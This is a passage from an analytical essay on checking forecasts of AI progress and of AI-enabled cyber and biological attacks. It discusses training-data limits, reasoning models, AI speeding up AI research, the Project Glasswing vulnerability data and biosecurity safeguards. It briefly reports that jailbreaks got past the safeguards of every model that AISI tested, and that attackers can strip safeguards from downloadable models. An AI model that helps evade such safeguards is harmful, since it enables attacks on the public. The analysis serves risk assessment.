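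Forecasters can guard against this by fixing the formula and a range for k before they see the outcome, and publishing forecasts for both ends of the range. With an R0 of 2.5, growth stalls at 18 daily deaths per million if k is 0.05 and at 4.6 if k is 0.2. Forecasters should also name an observation that would prove them wrong. For example, if k is 0.1, R should be about 0.34 once people have had time to react to 20 daily deaths per million. If the epidemic is still growing several weeks after deaths reach that level, people are reacting much less than the model assumes. The forecaster should then lower k and raise the forecast instead of inventing a new reason why the response is about to begin.

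## Checking forecasts of AI capability

Developments already in progress can make AI capability grow faster or slower than forecast. A new training method can remove an obstacle that the forecaster expected to slow progress, and a shortage of money or electricity can slow a trend that the forecaster expected to continue. A forecaster who looks for only one of these two kinds of development will consistently err in the same direction.

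### The forecast that training text would run out

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examined how long the supply of text would last. The largest collection then held about 2 trillion words and was doubling in size every 16 months. The researchers estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and the better web pages, and that this stock was growing by only 4 to 5 percent a year.

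Use of high-quality text had to grow about four and a half times to reach the available stock, which takes a little over two doublings, or about three years. The researchers concluded that if trends continued, developers would probably use up this text before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would run out some time between 2030 and 2050.

They warned that the growth of AI models might then slow unless developers found new data or learned to use less of it. They listed possible remedies, including better filters for ordinary web pages, training methods that need less data, and text written by AI, which could make the supply "virtually infinite". But they did not estimate how much any of these would add.

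Villalobos and colleagues had forecast a shortage of high-quality text, but before it was due, developers learned to filter usable text from the general web and to train on the same text more than once. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this was roughly 11 trillion words, already more than the estimated stock of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for both methods when they revised their forecast that year.

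| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest published training set | 2 trillion words | 15 trillion tokens |
| Usable text | 9 trillion words | about 400 trillion tokens |
| When developers will have used it all | before 2026 | 2028 (range 2026 to 2032) |

In words, the new stock was over thirty times the old one, mainly because the researchers had changed their view of what was usable. Part of the new forecast rests on a rule for how much text a training run needs:

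tokens = √(20 × C / 6)

A large training run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a run of that size needs 13 trillion tokens of text. A run with a thousand times as much computing needs only about 32 times as much text, or about 400 trillion tokens.

Developers' use of text would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to go from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028. At that rate, even a large addition to the stock would delay a shortage only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, if developers could overcome the privacy problems. Ten million people writing all day would add 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Steady gains in efficiency help more, as they did for resources in the *Limits to Growth* model. If the amount of text needed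 for the same benefit fell 2.3-fold every year, developers' use of text would stop growing.

AI-written text looked more promising. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or over 36 trillion a year. Training on such text worked well where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere the results were mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output produced less varied and less realistic output. Villalobos and colleagues still thought developers would probably overcome the shortage.

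By late 2026, developers had probably used as much text as the researchers had counted as high-quality in the 2022 forecast. The predicted slowdown did not follow, because developers no longer depended on that category. The period in the revised forecast has only just begun, and few leading developers publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. Anyone who turned either version into a date for the end of AI progress left out remedies that the researchers themselves had listed.

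### The claim that scaling had stalled

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed larger models, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns.

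OpenAI had published a way round the problem two months earlier. On 12 September it released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The full o1 averaged 74 percent on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also published charts showing that accuracy kept rising with more computing, either for reinforcement learning or for thinking before each answer.

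In November 2024 this response was already under way, as dwarf wheat was when it had been planted on only a few hundred thousand acres. A careful forecaster would have had doubts about it, because the evidence came mainly from mathematics, science and programming. Those doubts were a reason to give it less weight in the forecast, but not to leave it out.

Within weeks, in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 24 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The best score was about 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

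The reports about Orion were probably accurate. Pretraining had always had diminishing returns, because each equal gain required multiplying the amount of computing rather than adding a fixed amount. The mistake was to infer that progress was stalling because this method was getting expensive. Sutskever did not make that mistake, and said that what mattered now was scaling the right thing.

Pretraining also kept contributing to progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that four things would all drive progress through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. In October 2026, Todd wrote that all four had done so up to that point.

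### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Who | What they expected | What happened |
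| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (December 2024) | AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI can do three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
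| Most forecasters | People use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Todd | 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September |
| Todd | 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Company leaders | Various advances within six months | Mostly within 6 to 18 months |

(The hours in the third row are the time a skilled person would need.)

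Todd's case suggests that neglecting work already in progress explains only part of the misses. Todd had named all four drivers and given reasons to think they would continue, but still forecast a FrontierMath score about a third of the real one. One of two other reasons Todd gives is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. Todd therefore often forecast something halfway between, which was cautious and reasonable at the time.

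The other reason is arithmetic. On a test where scores are still low, steady progress tends to multiply the score. Suppose a model's score rises from 5 to 10 percent in six months. A forecaster who adds five points every six months expects 25 percent after another year and a half, while one who keeps doubling expects 80. They disagree by 55 points without either having overlooked a single project. (Doubling has to stop before 100 percent, so that method fails later on.)

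The worst miss was in mathematics, where Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and ones that need new ideas, so he misjudged how hard the task was. The researchers probably made much of their 28-year error for the same reason, although they answered three months after o1-preview came out.

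Forecasters did much better on some questions where the new method was already visible. Epoch AI compared a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. It probably helped that forecasters who knew about o3's 24 percent on FrontierMath could start from it, and that the forecasts covered only one year, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

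An experiment like the one proposed for measuring beta could distinguish neglect from caution, but nobody seems to have run one on the forecasts Todd scored. The misses are also not independent, because most of them resulted from one surprise, the success of reasoning models. Forecasters did well on slower-moving questions. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

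A smaller case from 2026 looks more like neglect. In August, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* described departures at Google DeepMind and three missed release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put the lab's odds of reaching the state of the art again at zero. It acknowledged that Gemini 4 was coming, but took the lab's leadership changes as a sign that its own staff were not excited about the model.

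By the end of September, Google was giving selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon. The model scored 53 on a broad index of AI ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That put Google back among the top three labs, though not necessarily in first place. Low odds might have been fair in August, but zero was too low because Google was only weeks from giving the model to its first users.

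### Brakes that a fast forecast can leave out

For two years, almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Forecasters who respond by moving every forecast earlier could now overestimate the pace, because several developments already under way could slow it.

Electricity shortages take the longest to fix. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres, and that new transmission lines often take many years to build. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that training a large model now takes gigawatts of power for months, and that expansion has to wait for chip deliveries and buildings. But the trend already reflects existing shortages, so a forecaster should lower the forecast only if the shortages are likely to get worse.

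Changes in funding affect computing power after a delay. The PHLX index of chip company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. If investors become less willing to pay for data centres, computing power will keep growing for a while, because companies have already ordered chips and begun construction. The effect would show up perhaps one to three years later. A forecaster who sees no slowdown in early 2027 and concludes that the share falls didn't matter would be overlooking the chips and data centres that were already on order.

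A failed release test delays public access to a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public waited about a month longer for a better model. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so such a delay should change a forecast of what AI can do in the laboratory less than a forecast of what customers can buy.

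A law could slow the use of AI to develop better AI. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that Congress require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. If a new generation takes six months, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine months at most, and to less in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model. This response to AI progress has barely begun, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that Congress passes the proposal and that it survives in that form.

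| Brake | Stage in late 2026 | What it delays first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power supply | already working | the largest training runs |
| Financing | in progress | data centres due in one to three years |
| Release tests | already working | public use |
| Compulsory waiting period | proposed | the next generation of models |
| Research stages that AI does not speed up | already working | every generation |

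### Google DeepMind's evidence on its own pace

Many forecasters who predict fast progress expect AI to speed up AI research, so that each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, a process often called *recursive self-improvement*. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, and reported that AI was automating some components while humans stayed involved.

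The lab's coding figures show how this can happen. 虎嗅网 reports that by September, AI was making 91.3 percent of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9 percent of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning a person had given instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1 percent, researchers set the direction, corrected the work over several rounds or rewrote core parts by hand.

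Even perfect automation of one stage has a limited effect on the whole. The rule is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computer design. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
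| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

If coding takes 30 percent of the time, then making it instant shortens a ten-month project to seven months. The remaining time goes on training runs, experiments and deciding what to try. 虎嗅网 adds that the easy improvements come first, so later ones take more experiments, and that open-ended research has no automatic test of whether an idea is good. These are real limits, but the calculation assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. If coding is instant, they can run many small experiments instead of one large one, which increases the share of the work that AI can speed up.

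Seven weeks later, DeepMind seemed to take a different view. Its leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four versions between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

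The two statements are compatible. According to Decrypt's October account of the safety report, Google's internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would have slowed without help, and AI may have kept it steady. AI would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. Something may also have changed between September and late November. Four releases in five weeks show how often Google released models, not how fast its research moves.

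The audiences also differed. A company has reason to be careful about claiming runaway progress in a safety report and to sound impressive in a newspaper interview. The October finding deserves more weight because Google set out to measure the pace of progress, but it covers only one lab, which had spent much of the year behind its rivals.

The trend in AI capability already includes AI's present contribution to research. Forecasters should predict earlier dates than the trend implies only if that contribution grows enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research problems.

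### Computing investment instead of assuming it

Many AI forecasts assume that spending on computing will follow a fixed trend. This can make them wrong in either direction, because spending would rise faster than the trend if AI became very profitable and fall below it if AI disappointed. GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, instead calculates investment as a response to the economic returns from AI.

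GATE models a feedback loop. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these determine *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This automation raises output, and the model then calculates the optimal amount of that output to invest in the next round.

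The model's users have to supply the numbers that are hardest to estimate. The most important is how much effective compute it would take to automate every task, which nobody knows even roughly. Users also have to estimate how much automation arrives before that point, how quickly research gets harder, and how well automated tasks can make up for those that still need people. Finally, they set *adjustment costs*, which make rapid expansion more expensive to account for constraints like slow chip factories and grid connections.

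An example much simpler than GATE shows why the loop matters. Suppose investors cut spending 20 percent below plan this year, and each shortfall causes one half as large the next year because weaker models earn less. The shortfalls are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, which add up to about 40 percent of a year's spending. A model with fixed spending would include only the first 20 percent. If each shortfall caused one just as large, the total would keep growing. The loop would also double the effect of an initial rise in spending above plan.

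GATE leaves out much of what could break the loop in practice. In its basic form, one planner with perfect foresight chooses investment for the whole economy. This planner doesn't panic, run out of credit or compete with rivals, so the model can't produce a fall in share prices like that of autumn 2026. It also leaves out safety scandals and government delays to releases. Like Jones's model of safety spending, GATE calculates how much people should invest, which under the default settings is far more than they actually do. It is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a date.

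### An audit of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, and its makers still track how it is doing. In it, an AI becomes better at AI research than any human in September 2027. This section checks only that date. (The next sections take up what such systems might do.)

An auditor should first check whether a forecast gives a median date or the most likely one. Todd points out that the scenario describes the most likely course of events, and that its makers' median dates were later. The auditor should also check which event the date is for. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasts of such different events can be decades apart even when the forecasters agree about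 AI.

Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's makers that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as they described. Revenue has grown faster than they described. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's events up to September 2027 span 29 months from publication. At 90 percent of the described pace, they would take until December 2027, at 80 percent until April 2028, and at 70 percent until September 2028. The estimated pace already reflects the effects of power shortages and release tests up to 2026.

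Forecasters need to account for new sources of delay. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that tighter financing delays a capability by six months, and a 10 percent chance that a compulsory waiting period delays it by four. The average delays are 1.8 and 0.4 months, so the forecast date moves later by a little over two months.

The scenario's assumption about AI research matters far more. In *AI 2027*, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods as opposed to more computing, in January 2027, and quadruples it from March. Even if the speed-up went no higher, the eight months to September would hold 2 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 30 months of ordinary progress. At 80 percent of the scenario's pace, the January stage arrives in about June 2027. What follows depends on the speed-up:

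| Speed-up after the January 2027 stage | AI better than any human researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Three- to fourfold, as in the scenario | April 2028 |
| Twofold | January 2029 |
| None | August 2030 |

The later dates are somewhat too late, because computing power would also grow during the extra years. Even so, this one assumption moves the forecast by up to 28 months.

There is little evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026, but Google found no significant overall acceleration in its own research that October. Kavukcuoglu later suggested that there was a speed-up, but gave no number. An auditor who takes the October finding seriously should move the forecast date towards 2029 or later, and be ready to make it earlier again if the leading labs report a measured speed-up.

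Sarma and colleagues want the labs to track this, and suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would first have to settle how to measure it. DeepMind passed that mark long ago if the measure is the share of code changes that AI makes, but it is not yet a quarter of the way there if the measure is the share of work that AI finishes almost alone.

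## Checking forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks

Forecasters of AI-enabled attacks usually start from what the latest models can do. To check a forecast, we also need to know what defenders are doing with the same models and how much difference it makes. Software flaws are a good place to begin, because companies publish the flaws they fix and security agencies list the ones attackers use. Defences against biological attack leave fewer records, so forecasters must rely more on expert judgement.

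### Early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own products and open-source software before attackers had a comparable model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 150 more organisations joined in June.

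This response was already under way for anyone forecasting in April. Mosk (2026) studied its first six months in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The data cover all 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appear only in China's national database. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The 13 firms were the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms had their own, weaker AI models, so the comparison measures what Mythos added beyond other AI tools.

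| Outcome at the firms with access | Compared with | Change after the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | up about 150% |
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese and Russian firms | up about 120% |
| Flaws disclosed, to May only | 26 large firms elsewhere | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within a month | Chinese firms | down about two thirds, from 1.4% |
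| Number exploited within three months | 26 large firms elsewhere | no clear change |
| Time taken to fix reported flaws | other vendors outside China | no slower |

The 40 percent figure matters more than the result for Russia, because the nine Russian firms disclosed only ten flaws between them. Mosk had to end the 40 percent comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when disclosures rose most. But the 26 firms could also use American AI models that Chinese firms could not. When Mosk accounted separately for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, the increase due to Mythos fell from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. Disclosures more than doubled relative to Chinese firms, but Mythos was probably not the only reason.

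The programme also affected people outside it. Many independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Mosk acknowledges that part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. Still, a forecaster who counted only the firms with access would miss some of the benefit.

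### A smaller share, but the same number

The fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited may not mean that anyone prevented an attack. Suppose firms used to disclose 1,000 flaws a year and attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.4 percent, within a month. A new tool then finds 1,200 more flaws that no attacker knows about. If attackers still exploit 14 of the 2,200, the share falls by 55 percent, to 0.6 percent, but the number of attacks stays the same.

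Mosk attributes the fall mainly to this kind of dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established". Both before and after the launch, the firms with access disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These numbers can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Defenders could still be preventing attacks that would have come later. If they find flaws before attackers do, there should eventually be fewer *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before they become public. Six months is too short to tell whether this is happening, because the 13 firms together had only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had largely developed the exploits they used between April and September before the launch.

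The result does count against the simpler fear that publishing more flaws would lead to more attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found the same across the software industry. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen 45 percent from the previous six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find. A forecaster who assumed that attacks rise in step with disclosures would have expected far too many attacks.

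But among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The count also gives every flaw equal weight, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Other figures for Project Glasswing look much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck made in November from Anthropic's public ledger. Seven months after the launch, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the ledger listed only 217 as fixed.

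Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher figure, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported to the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity had already noticed the mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that the records "just don't reconcile". Nobody has explained the gap, but even 629 is only 12 percent of the reported flaws.

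Both this count and Mosk's results can be right because they cover different software. Mosk studied flaws that large technology firms published, mostly in their own products. These firms employ security staff and usually publish a flaw when the fix is ready. The dashboard covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Before a flaw is fixed, Anthropic or an outside security firm has to check the finding, a maintainer has to read the report, and somebody has to write the patch.

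Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) says some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. It also says business customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. This fits the earlier cases, in which responses came sooner when somebody was paid to act.

We can estimate how quickly open-source maintainers are clearing their backlog of reported flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched on 22 May, and 5,087 reported and 629 patched by 2 November. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived.

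This overstates the work, because some reports will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic this autumn and found that 19 were not security flaws. He had confirmed six as real but minor. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

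The large firms may have a backlog too. Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month for all 13 firms. Mosk found that firms fixed flaws as quickly as before, but that finding covers only disclosed flaws, and outsiders can't see how many others are still waiting to be fixed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

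### What a forecast of cyberattacks needs

A risk forecast needs to estimate how much harm successful attacks will cause. The number of flaws found, the number fixed and the share exploited are only inputs to that estimate. A defensive programme reduces harm if it finds flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, developers fix them in time, and users install the fixes.

The last step, installing the fix, is often slow. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, in which organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to patch was 43 days. Mosk had no data on installation, so the results describe only the software that firms supply.

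Most of the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose better attack tools would raise the number of successful attacks through software flaws from 100 to 150 a year. Suppose also that defenders find half of the flaws attackers would have used, developers fix 60 percent of those in time, and 60 percent of users install the fixes before an attack. These efforts prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18 percent, of the attacks, leaving 123 a year. If developers fix only 12 percent, the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers have patched so far, these efforts prevent under 4 percent of the attacks, leaving about 145.

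Attacks rise in both cases, even though the programme works. A forecaster would be wrong to conclude from the rise that the programme had failed, or from its success that attacks would fall.

The forecaster also needs to know how long defenders will stay ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

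Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Compared with their 2025 average, 21 large organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, so spending on the search probably jumped as well. Earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Its main advantages in searching seemed to be raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered, although Garrity's later comparison casts some doubt on its severity ratings.

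If money explains much of the increase, defenders without access to Mythos could get some of the benefit by spending more on public models, and the increase could fade when the free credits run out.

We can roughly estimate the head start. Mosk reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download these Chinese models and remove their safeguards. If the American trend takes seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview and downloadable models take another four to seven, downloadable models will match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's range alone could make those dates four months earlier or six months later. Some attackers may get this capability sooner by stealing access to a company's model or evading its safeguards. In June, Anthropic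 released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

At the recent pace, open-source maintainers would patch fewer than 500 more of the reported flaws by the start of April 2027. Attackers with a model as good as Mythos Preview could then look for the other 4,000 or so. A forecaster who expects the defenders' head start to protect open-source software therefore has to expect patching to speed up a great deal, and should be able to say who will do the work. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers scan their own code and sort the findings themselves, but the tool saves Anthropic's time more obviously than the maintainers' time.

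### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Patching is only one kind of response. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts responses by when they act. Some *avoid* a harmful use of AI by making it harder or less likely, others *defend* against it so that an attempt does little or no harm, and the rest *remedy* the harm afterward. The following table applies these categories to both kinds of attack.

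| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | models that refuse dangerous requests; restricted access | the same, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA |
| Defend | patches; stronger login checks | air filtering; protective masks; early detection |
| Remedy | backups; recovery teams | treatment; vaccines made after an outbreak begins |

Bernardi and colleagues argued that limiting what AI can do, or who can use it, gets harder over time because falling costs let more developers build AI with a given ability. Forecasters should therefore expect these limits to weaken unless someone keeps strengthening them, and should check separately whether defences are improving. A forecast that counts only AI companies' safeguards leaves out two of the table's three rows.

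The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found only limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice. Project Glasswing is unusual in having a comparison group. Most estimates of what a safeguard against biological attacks would achieve come from asking experts.

### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

The largest such exercise is a 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with excellent records, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI had certain abilities or if certain safeguards were in place.

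| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
| --- | --- |
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed at 0.3 percent, the chance of such an epidemic within a decade would be about 3 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent.

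The 0.4 percent estimate should be compared with the 1.25 percent estimate, not the 1.5 percent one, because the experts considered the safeguards only in scenarios where AI helped non-experts to make the virus. In those scenarios, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds, or about nine tenths.

The baseline of 0.3 percent is the experts' overall forecast, not the risk in a world without advanced AI, so it averages over worlds where AI passes the virology test and worlds where it doesn't. If the risk is 1.5 percent when AI passes, the overall figure can be as low as 0.3 percent only if the chance of passing is at most one in five, though medians from a group need not obey this rule exactly. The experts did think AI was unlikely to pass soon, and most participants expected it to pass after 2030. But when the institute and the research group SecureBio ran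 the test, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a forecast of 1.5 percent. But when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people for a second study, begun in August 2025, their median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now also included outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. The two groups had different mixes of experts and forecasters, which may explain some of the gap. The first group, asked to imagine an AI that could pass the test, may also have imagined one that was more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. If so, their conditional forecast was out of date because its condition had come true in a way they did not expect.

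### Which safeguards exist, and what partial adoption achieves

The first safeguard in the study would require companies to keep the most advanced models on their own computers, so that nobody could download them, and to protect them against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's refusals. The second safeguard was a legal requirement in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen their orders.

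According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards have become harder to evade. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a jailbreak for every model they tested, but that one model took them over seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The safeguards are still only a partial defense, because the leading Chinese models are free to download and only months behind the most capable models.

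The second safeguard was less advanced at the end of 2025. Many large DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily. The United States had tied screening to federal research money but in May ordered the rules rewritten, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December. None of these measures was the legal requirement described in the study. For a forecast about 2028, compulsory screening is best treated as a response in progress that may not arrive everywhere in time.

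To estimate the effect of partial adoption, we need to know what each safeguard does alone. As an illustration, we can assume the two are equally strong and work independently. Together they let through about 10.5 percent of the added risk, so each alone would let through the square root of that, about 32 percent. We can also assume that a safeguard with half coverage works on half of would-be attackers and has no effect on the rest.

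| Model safeguards | DNA screening | Risk for the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 1.25% |
| half | none | 0.93% |
| full | none | 0.61% |
| half | half | 0.72% |
| half, but half of those blocked find a way round | half, but half of those blocked find a way round | 0.96% |
| full | full | 0.40% |

If both safeguards have half coverage, they remove 56 percent of the added risk, assuming that blocked attackers don't look for a way around them. If half of those blocked switch to an unprotected model or a supplier that does not screen, the safeguards remove only 31 percent. If everyone blocked can switch, they remove nothing. Attackers need only one unprotected model and one supplier that does not screen, so the last few developers and suppliers without safeguards matter far more than their market share suggests.

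Both safeguards are forms of avoidance. Better air filtering or faster vaccines would reduce deaths from an epidemic however it started, including one caused by a laboratory accident, which an AI model's refusals would do little to prevent.

### A laboratory trial of AI help

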